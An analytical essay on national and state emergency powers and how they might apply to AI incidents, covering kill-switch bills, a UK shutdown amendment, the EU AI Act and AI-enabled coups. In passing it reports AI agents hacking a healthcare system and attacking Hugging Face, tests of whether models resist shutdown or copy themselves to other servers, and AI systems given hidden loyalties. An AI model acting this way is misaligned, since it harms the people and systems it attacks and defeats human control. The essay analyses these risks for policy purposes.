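In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund fully. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts that the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end it, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Those votes would have ended the emergency under the original act, whereas under the current one 34 senators can keep any emergency going by upholding a president's veto.

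Congress has also shown little interest in using its own powers to end emergencies. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin 2023), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that Congress ignored the six-month reviews until the dispute over the wall. Reviewing an old emergency takes a lot of work and wins few votes. Any member can in theory force a vote on ending an emergency, but Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* reports that by October 2025 House leaders had blocked every attempt to end any of Trump's second-term emergencies. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Joe Biden already planned to end it the next month.

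Yearly renewal was supposed to make presidents reconsider each emergency, but it has become routine. In January 2026, Trump used a single short notice to extend five emergencies about the borders, drug cartels and trade (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border*, 2026). The number of emergencies in force rose from 31 in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019) to 41 in June 2023 (Canaparo and Larkin) and 48 in early 2026 (The Preamble). The oldest, which Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was still in force in June 2026.

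The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows how carelessly national emergencies can be managed. No president seems to have renewed or ended the 2009 swine flu emergency. One of the emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 before President Donald Trump renewed it. In 2014, President Barack Obama ended the measures taken under an emergency over Iraqi property but not the emergency itself, which presidents have kept renewing.

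The total overstates how much the United States resembles a dictatorship. Most of these emergencies allow sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account. Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve this law, and she thinks all five at least arguably required immediate action. But the same declaration can give a president access to 137 legal powers, including some to take over communications networks and control transport inside the country. For decades, presidents mostly chose not to use these powers, but such restraint is a weak safeguard.

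Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counts orders that contain the word "emergency" but do not rely on IEEPA, and finds that Trump issued about as many in one year as other recent presidents did in their whole time in office. The measure is crude, but the gap is too large to be only a matter of wording.

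Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration obstructed wind power. Diamond argues that a government worried about a shortage would not block a source of electricity. A defender could reply that the grid needs power on windless days. Even so, Congress was in session and could have debated the question, so the argument that emergencies require speed does little to justify one that Trump has since renewed for a second year.

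### Would courts or expiry dates work better?

In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, holding that the law did not authorize them. The ruling limited what the president could do in an emergency but did not decide whether there was one. The emergency over trade deficits remained in effect, and Trump renewed it in March, according to the Brennan Center.

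Diamond thinks judges should examine the president's reasons more closely when a government has repeatedly acted in bad faith. Canaparo and Larkin doubt that judges would do this, and they oppose writing a definition of "emergency" into law. They argue that any definition broad enough to cover an unforeseen crisis would be vague, and that judges would hesitate to overrule a president who might turn out to be right. Courts have often refused to review the declaration of a national emergency, but a judge Trump had appointed blocked him from sending National Guard troops to Portland, Oregon, because his claims did not match the facts.

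Canaparo and Larkin prefer limits that don't depend on judges. They support much of the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would require Congress to renew that approval every year. They would also limit emergencies to two years and repeal emergency powers in areas where Congress can act quickly enough. They take the two-year limit from the Constitution, which forbids Congress to fund the army for longer than that at a time, even during an invasion. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, has proposed a five-year limit.

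A two-year limit on emergency declarations would force Congress to put long-running sanctions, such as those on Iran, into ordinary law. This would make them harder to lift in a negotiation, but lawmakers would at least have to vote for them. Passing any reform is the harder problem, because the president can veto a bill that reduces his own power.

### Michigan and Pennsylvania

Michigan and Pennsylvania got around this problem because their constitutions allow some changes without the governor's consent. Both states had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature during the pandemic, so the disputes were partly partisan.

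Pennsylvania lawmakers voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency. The state supreme court ruled that he could veto the resolution, using reasoning similar to the US Supreme Court's in *Chadha*. That September, a federal judge called Wolf's rules "shockingly arbitrary," according to Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?*, but an appeals court let them stay in force while the case continued. In May 2021, voters narrowly approved two constitutional amendments. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority in both houses can end it sooner without the governor's signature.

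A 1976 Michigan law required the legislature's approval to extend a state of emergency beyond 28 days. When lawmakers refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state supreme court struck down the 1945 law in October 2020 by four votes to three. Hundreds of thousands of voters then signed a petition for its repeal, which the legislature approved in July 2021. Whitmer could not veto the repeal because it began as a petition.

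The table compares these limits with the federal ones.

| Rule | If lawmakers do nothing | Support the executive needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act in 1976 | Continues if the president renews it | Half of either house |
| National Emergencies Act today | Continues if the president renews it | Just over a third of either house |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (proposed) | Ends after 30 days | Majority of both houses |
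| Michigan | Ends after 28 days | Majority of both houses |
| Pennsylvania | Ends after 21 days | Majority of both houses |
| Ackerman's proposal | Ends after a week or two | Majority at first, rising to 80 percent |

Pennsylvania's legislature used its new power within weeks to end the COVID-19 emergency. In August 2021, it also let an emergency over opioid overdoses expire, which Governor Tom Wolf had been renewing every 90 days since January 2018. Wolf said the emergency helped agencies work together, while Republican leaders replied that ordinary laws could deal with a long-term problem. The limit did not prevent fast action when part of a major highway in Philadelphia collapsed in June 2023. Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency, and crews reopened the road in 12 days.

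In both states, health officials tried to continue some restrictions without an emergency. Within days of the Michigan ruling, the state health department used a public health law to require masks and limit gatherings, and it kept many of these rules until June 2021. Pennsylvania's health secretary ordered masks in schools in August 2021, after the emergency had ended, but the state supreme court threw out the order that December.

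## What is an AI emergency, and what may governments do in one?

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that his words had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders used the phrase to express how urgently he wanted Congress to pass a law.

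Bernie Sanders had several very different worries when he called AI a national emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he mentioned recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an OpenAI agent that had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he also feared AI would one day escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, and that it would cost millions of people their jobs. People use "AI emergency" to mean an incident under way, a feared future danger or social disruption, but emergency law is well suited only to the first.

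### Incidents, feared dangers and social disruption

Suppose AI agents break into a power company's control systems in January and two million people lose their heating. Existing disaster law covers most of what the government has to do, such as opening shelters, rationing fuel and sending soldiers with generators. It makes little difference whether the cause was an ice storm or a computer program. Everyone can also tell when the emergency is over, because the power comes back on.

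Disaster law is less useful for stopping the agents themselves. An ice storm passes on its own, but an AI agent may continue until someone finds the computers it runs on and switches it off. Those computers may belong to a company in another country. Many proposals for new AI emergency powers therefore focus on shutting systems down.

Deciding how serious an incident must be to count as an emergency is also hard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of 429 incidents in its 2025 review as "nationally significant," according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. That label covers everything from a "significant incident" to a "national cyber emergency," so most of the 204 would not have justified emergency powers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that AI companies define in advance which events count as incidents and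 promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The idea comes from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Agreeing on definitions early makes it harder for companies to play down incidents and for governments to exaggerate them.

A feared danger is harder to fit into emergency law, which often requires harm that has started or is about to start. The evidence of danger may be a test result inside a company. A government that acts may also never learn whether it was right, because if no disaster follows, it may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger.

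The harm from false alarms depends heavily on how long the government's response lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous. A safety test flags 9 of these and 51 safe models, so only 15 percent of the flagged models are dangerous. Pausing a model for a week gives experts enough time to find out whether it is safe. Each pause does 1 unit of harm, and a disaster does 100. Pausing all 60 flagged models therefore does 60 units of harm and prevents 900.

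If the government instead keeps all 60 switched off for two years, the pauses cost about 6,200, and ignoring the test would have been better. But if each disaster would cost 10,000, even the two-year pauses are worth it. Much of the disagreement about feared dangers is about how much a disaster would cost. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone will accept many long false alarms that someone who expects expensive hacks would not.

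Social disruption fits emergency law worst. In October 2025, Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to Gioino. Even if this happened within a few years, Congress would have time to debate it. The most useful remedies, such as unemployment benefits and retraining, also need money that legislatures control. And an emergency over jobs would have no clear end, as was true of Hindenburg's economic decrees in the 1930s.

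Job losses could still lead to a conventional emergency. If unemployed people riot, the government can impose a curfew and arrest those who break it. These powers would restrict the people who lost their jobs but not the companies whose products replaced them.

### What American law allows

Congress wrote none of the main federal emergency laws with AI in mind, so a president would have to adapt them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry, most of which don't require a declared emergency. The president can make companies fill certain orders first, expand production with loans and subsidies, and let competitors make joint plans that antitrust law would normally forbid. After an AI attack on the power grid, for example, the president could make manufacturers fill the damaged utility's orders for new transformers first.

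The Defense Production Act originally covered only military and atomic energy production. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how Congress added energy production in 1980, after the oil crisis, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after September 11. This looks like a ratchet in state power, since crises left behind a wider definition of "national defense." Presidents have also stretched the definition. Trump used the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it to speed up baby formula production.

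In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of advanced AI models report how they trained and tested them. Mehra argues that he exceeded his authority, because the act is meant to ensure supplies of essential goods and he was mostly responding to harms that had not happened. But Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly cite a section that lets the president demand information. His defenders can add that "national defense" now includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model that is good at hacking could threaten. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question. On either reading, the act helps a president get goods, services and perhaps information from AI companies, but it does not clearly let a president switch a model off.

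IEEPA, the main US sanctions law, gives the president powers only after he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then freeze foreigners' property and block transactions in which they have an interest. In August 2023, more than three years before Sanders's speech, Biden declared such an emergency over sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies.

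IEEPA would be useful against a foreign company whose agents attacked American hospitals, but it is poorly suited to dealing with an American company that loses control of its own model. The law also exempts "informational materials," such as books and films, and a company could argue that a downloadable AI model is one of them.

The president's powers over communications are more drastic. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets him close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. He can do the same with radio in any "national emergency." Franklin Roosevelt used the radio powers after Pearl Harbor. Lawyers disagree about how far the section covers the internet. Shutting down a network might stop AI agents from coordinating, but it would also cut off the engineers trying to repair the damage.

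State governors may have the broadest powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that many states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but defined a disaster to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict people's movements and take private property. These powers might let a governor take over a data center and turn it off, though the owner would surely go to court.

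Because none of these laws gives the government a clear power to shut down AI systems, some members of Congress want to create one. A bipartisan House bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the power would apply to systems that the department considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm." This wording would cover systems that have not yet caused harm as well as those that have. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when doing so would be justified (Frazier (2026), in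 *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*).

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's broadest emergency law, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, defines an emergency mainly by its effects, such as serious disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to communications, transport or health services. An AI attack on the power grid would clearly qualify. Ministers can make new rules under the Act only if the emergency is happening or about to happen, the rules are needed urgently, and existing laws are inadequate. A vague fear about next year's AI models wouldn't be enough, and slow job losses probably wouldn't be either.

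If an event meets these conditions, ministers can ban travel and gatherings and take or destroy property. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones. These limits are much tighter than those on a US president. But nobody knows how well they would work, because ministers did not use Part 2 even during the pandemic, as Mason observes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*.

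In 2026, some members of Parliament proposed a narrower power to deal with AI. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to strengthen protection against cyberattacks. Alex Sobel is a Labour member, and his cosponsors included Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The amendment would let ministers create a power to order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems it runs, if they had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

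- someone or something has compromised an important network or information system;
- an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

This test is stricter than the one in the House bill because an incident must already have happened. It is also more practical in one respect, since data center operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep secure communication channels open and hold regular exercises. These preparations matter because a legal power to close a data center is of little use if nobody there responds outside working hours.

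The amendment is weaker on ending a shutdown. A minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament would not have to approve the order. The amendment also sets no maximum length for a shutdown, and a data center could reopen only after its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel or change measures that ministers took to enforce the rules, and the court could award compensation. British judges now generally examine a minister's "reasonable grounds", although they declined to do so in 1941.

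The House of Commons debated the bill and the proposed amendments on June 16 (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By late August, the bill had moved to the House of Lords, where members had proposed further changes (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Ministers would have to write detailed regulations before Sobel's clause could create a working off switch. The bill also lets ministers issue directions for national security, a separate power that might achieve some of the same things.

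The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, permanent powers instead of emergency ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models itself. If it finds serious evidence of a large-scale risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

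The EU's approach works best for dangers that are feared but have not yet caused harm, since the Commission can investigate them without declaring an emergency. It works less well for an attack that spreads within hours, because requesting documents and testing a model take time. The powers also have no expiry date, as is normal for a regulator, so the limits have to come from the courts and from how precisely the law defines a risk.

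### Control over companies and control over citizens

A law that lets a government switch off an AI model is very different from one that lets it impose a curfew. The table shows what existing laws allow a government to do to each group.

| Law | When it applies | AI companies | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | National defense needs | Put certain orders first, perhaps supply information | Few direct limits |
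| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Block deals with foreigners | Freeze assets linked to the threat |
| Communications Act | War, or any national emergency for radio | Close or take over networks | Lose access to communications |
| Governors' laws | Disasters, often including man-made ones | Take property, suspend regulations | Restrict movement |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Urgent threat of serious damage | Take or destroy property | Ban travel and gatherings |
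| EU AI Act | Serious evidence of a large-scale risk | Restrict or recall a model | No direct limits |

The laws that give governments the most power over citizens are old ones that apply to almost any disaster. Newer laws and proposals mostly restrict companies. A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system has a good reason to use a narrow law, and people should be suspicious if it responds by banning demonstrations.

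The distinction is imperfect because people depend on what companies run. Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on data centers. Closing one to stop an AI system could also take down a bank's website or a hospital's records, so an order to switch off a single model would usually do less harm. Restricting access to a model also limits what its users can read, write and build, which is a real loss of freedom, though a much smaller one than house arrest.

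### Do governments have too much power or too little?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis." Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes this line and adds that the centre considers voluntary commitments from AI companies an inadequate safeguard. According to TIME, the centre wants officials to be able, in an emergency, to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models.

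The center's claim is too strong if taken literally. The Civil Contingencies Act would probably let ministers close a British data center during a serious attack. The center's argument about preparation is stronger, because the act applies only when an emergency has begun or is about to. By then, officials who had never seen a company's test results would have to decide within hours which systems to shut down. Britain also has limited power over models that American companies run on American computers.

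The Cato Institute is more worried about governments doing too much. It cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 percent considered this significantly or moderately likely. It fears that officials will respond to such anxiety by claiming emergency powers before there is an emergency. It therefore proposes several limits on governors:

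- They should need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning should not be enough.
- A declaration should lapse quickly, for example after 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- Every extension should require a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as taking property.

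Most of this agrees with the evidence on earlier emergencies. The 14-day limit would still allow a fast response in the first hours. The requirement for independent findings is the hardest to meet, because experts cannot verify a danger in a model they have never examined. They need access beforehand, and a company has little reason to volunteer evidence that could get its product shut down. Cato's objective trigger therefore seems to need something like the information-sharing powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants. The two positions are more compatible than they look, since a government could have strong powers to learn about AI models but only weak powers to act alone.

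The Cato Institute also published a reply to Sanders. It accepts that his speech invoked no emergency powers, but warns that calling AI's ordinary progress an emergency will make people less likely to listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also argues that stopping AI development would sacrifice benefits such as better responses to natural disasters. The first objection is weaker because there have already been incidents. The second is mainly an argument against Sanders's bill, which has little to do with emergency powers.

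TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human abilities in most respects), and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. These are severe controls on companies, but Congress would have to debate and pass them, whereas in a presidential emergency one person acts first and lawmakers object later. The drawback is that a permanent law doesn't expire if the danger turns out to be smaller than Sanders thinks.

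### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The US government responded to the year's incidents mostly by asking companies to control themselves. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before their release. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, later called for more government oversight, but Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" for companies to beg for regulation. His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, but it doesn't show that the danger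 is imaginary.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, check the monitoring with an internal team, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The accord has no enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). It became more specific at a meeting on December 3, when the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether the companies miss a deadline.

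Other parts of the government have used or considered stronger measures. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies that could force executives to testify and hand over documents. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Its head, Jay Clayton, is also responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" to the country, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI.)

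The force held its first meeting in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said it was considering making such reports mandatory. To show why, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). A government that learns of small failures like this one, which fell far short of a national emergency, has a better chance of preventing large ones. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027.

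Trump refused to support new rules, but his administration still intervened in the AI industry. AP mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. In June, a member of the British Parliament complained that the US government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Under a detailed law, AI companies would face limits, but they would also know in advance what they had to do, and judges would have a standard to apply. Without one, more depends on what the president thinks of a particular company. The incidents seem to have given the executive more discretion over AI companies without expanding its legal powers much, and none of these measures imposed emergency limits on ordinary citizens.

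Companies have also acted on their own. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced shortly before Sanders's speech that the company was halting development of its most advanced models because humans might lose control of them. Such a pause can take effect immediately and needs no emergency law, but the company can end it at any time, and its competitors don't have to follow.

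In Britain, Sobel introduced a separate bill in September, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI (UnHerd (2026)). The bill would also create permanent powers to monitor and control AI development (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

Congress may become more active in January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need many Republican votes to pass an AI law that Trump vetoed. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats will also hold 30 governorships.

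California has the most detailed plan. A state report published on November 16 recommends letting officials order an immediate halt to a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would apply while judges reviewed it, but developers could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked, cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate what happened.

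The plan meets several of Cato's conditions, since it sets a high standard of evidence and limits officials to one kind of power. But it relies on judges, where Cato wants a legislative vote. Relying on judges may work better for an order against one company than for a general state of emergency, because the company has lawyers and a strong reason to sue. A court would still have to understand the technical evidence quickly, and judges may hesitate to let a model be turned back on after experts have called it catastrophic.

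The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *California moves to seize the AI off switch from companies* that the state would issue the emergency order only if developers, who would be responsible for containing a problem first, failed or refused to do so. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Independent experts would regularly test whether the shutdown procedures worked, including whether a model could resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers.

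California's legislature has not yet passed any of this, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with it to do so. According to the report, a model already running on independent servers elsewhere would also be hard to disable, so it could keep running even after California issued a lawful order.

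## Would AI make emergency controls harder to undo?

AI would probably make emergency controls harder to undo, mainly because a government could keep them running cheaply and enforce them with fewer people. A more common worry is that AI threats will never end, so the emergencies won't either. The American law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument in a lecture on presidential power.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that Congress and the courts have done little to limit emergency powers. He thinks these powers were limited mainly because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI could remove this limit by helping attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks faster than defenders can respond. In his example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water treatment plants. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency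 powers, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the systems can be used again in the next crisis.

### Do emergencies end because threats end?

Formal emergencies have been common and long-lasting in the United States, which had 48 in force in early 2026. But the most severe measures, such as mass detention, usually ended, and Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing if it is about those measures. Britain's detentions ended with the war in Europe, while India and France lifted their emergencies even though the threat had not visibly ended. A permanent threat would remove one common reason for lifting an emergency, but an emergency could still end if the government lost an election.

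A threat that never goes away may also stop looking like an emergency. Rozenshtein notes that automated systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests to the US government every year, and presidents don't declare an emergency for each one. Governments also handle burglary, another persistent threat, through ordinary law. If AI attacks become routine, legislatures may make milder versions of the emergency powers permanent, as France's parliament did.

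It is also uncertain whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A program that finds a flaw in a power company's software for a hacker can also find it for the company. Attackers benefit most where repairs are slow, for example at a small water plant that can't easily shut down to replace old equipment. This suggests repeated crises in badly defended places rather than one continuous crisis. They could still have the effect Rozenshtein fears if each crisis begins before the government has lifted the controls from the last.

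### Why cheap monitoring is hard to end

Monitoring introduced in a crisis sometimes outlasts it. American surveillance powers from the years after 2001 mostly survived, while many governments shut down their COVID-19 tracing apps. AI could make monitoring more likely to last by reducing the number of people needed to run it. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military program in which 20 people using AI to analyze video can do work that used to take 2,000.

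As a made-up example, suppose each analyst costs $100,000 a year. A program with 2,000 analysts would cost $200 million a year, while one with 20 analysts and $8 million of computing would cost $10 million. When the crisis ends, a legislator looking for money for schools has a good reason to close the first program but may not notice the second.

Having fewer employees could also make a program easier to close. In Higgs's account of the ratchet, officials who gain from emergency programs lobby to keep them. Twenty analysts have little lobbying power, but the company that sells the software may lobby effectively to keep the program.

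AI monitoring is also easier to reuse. If a system already reads everyone's messages to look for hackers, an official can make it look for strike organizers by changing its instructions. Deleting the messages may not be enough to undo this, because the agency could keep a model it had trained on them. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission dealt with a similar problem by making the photo app company Everalbum delete photos from deactivated accounts and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. An emergency law could include the same requirement, though someone would have to check that a secretive agency had complied.

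AI could also make existing rules much harsher. Rozenshtein points out that police and prosecutors have never been able to pursue every violation, and that lawmakers set penalties with this in mind. If police catch one in fifty people who break a curfew, most people can still visit a sick relative at night. The same curfew takes away much more freedom if cameras identify all fifty. But voters may turn against a rule sooner if it punishes them and not just an unpopular minority.

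### Would courts step in?

Rozenshtein claims that courts usually defer to the president in emergencies. He cites Supreme Court decisions that upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the treatment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and Trump's first-term travel bans. He also mentions exceptions. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In *Hamdi* (2004) and *Boumediene* (2008), it allowed people detained after September 11 to challenge their detention. In his lecture, Rozenshtein gave Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of broad presidential power, but the Court struck them down four months later.

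A few famous cases suggest that it matters who is suing, though they can't show how often courts defer. The steel companies knew exactly what Truman had taken from them, sued immediately, and won in less than two months. Lakhdar Boumediene spent more than six years at Guantánamo Bay before the Court ruled in his favor.

People under secret surveillance may never find out that they have a reason to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by 5–4 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was collecting their messages. Rozenshtein's claim therefore seems too strong for emergency orders against companies but about right for secret monitoring. AI could make such monitoring even harder to review. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system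 that is kept secret from outsiders and that even the officials in charge can't fully explain.

The president could lose control as well. In another of Rozenshtein's examples, an American military AI detects a foreign intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and decides in about a second to counterattack, under rules that officials approved in advance. The president learns about it at breakfast. The state acts faster than any human could, but the president makes no decision that night. Greater state capacity would therefore not necessarily mean greater executive discretion.

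### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments need people to enforce emergency controls, such as soldiers at roadblocks and police to make arrests. A ruler has to keep enough of them loyal, which makes it risky to harm the towns and families they come from. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

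Refusal often fails, though. In Beijing that same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders who obeyed.

If machines did this work, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people. Citizens could also lose influence if the government got most of its taxes from a few AI companies. It would have less to fear from a general strike, just as rulers with large oil revenues depend less on taxing their people.

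Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that the same change could help a small group seize power, because it would no longer need many people to go along with it. They describe three dangers:

- a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally;
- someone who builds AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which might carry over to later systems if AI does the work of building them;
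- a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

An emergency would make it easier for a president to give the army AI systems that are loyal to the president personally, since the president could order the army to deploy them quickly and skip the usual tests. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, audits to find hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for more than one institution.

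With such safeguards, machines might restrain a president better than soldiers do. Suppose robots had guarded South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024. Robots instructed to obey the president would have kept the lawmakers out, while robots instructed to obey the constitution should have let them in and left after the vote to lift martial law. But Rozenshtein warns that nobody yet knows how to teach an AI system what following the law means. The robots would also have had to decide within minutes whether Yoon's actions were constitutional, which took the Constitutional Court four months.

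This future is also some way off. Armies still consist mostly of people, and even a force of drones needs technicians, programmers and suppliers who could refuse to help. A ruler can watch or bribe 500 engineers more easily than 500,000 soldiers, although losing a few of them might disable the whole force. AI systems also don't always do what their owners want. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a cautious dictator might hesitate to rely on similar agents for his own security.

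Soldiers who can disobey can also stage coups, including against elected governments. Automation could make such coups less likely and so increase political stability. But it would also remove one of citizens' last protections against a government that refuses to give up its emergency powers.

### Cheaper repression in the revolt example

In the invented example of a revolt, the elite extended the vote because this cost it 25, while repression would have cost 35. Suppose that the 35 consisted of 20 for soldiers' pay and privileges, 10 for the risk that they would change sides, and 5 for equipment. If automation cuts the cost of pay and privileges to 3 and that of the risk to 2, but raises the cost of equipment to 10, repression costs 15, and the elite represses the majority instead of giving it the vote. It would do the same if repression cost any amount below 25.

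Better surveillance could protect the elite even if repression stayed expensive. In the original example, a revolt always succeeds, and in a crisis the majority gains 40 from it and loses 30. If the police can find the organizers early and a revolt succeeds only half the time, the majority can expect to gain 20 and still lose 30. People then stay at home, and the elite doesn't have to offer them anything. With these payoffs, a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 percent (30/40).

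But AI could also make revolts more attractive, for example by putting people out of work. The table compares invented examples of these changes.

| Change | What the majority expects from a revolt | The elite's cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 − 30 = 10 | Extend the vote, at a cost of 25 |
| Repression costs 15 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Repress, at a cost of 15 |
| A revolt succeeds half the time | 20 − 30 = −10 | Do nothing |
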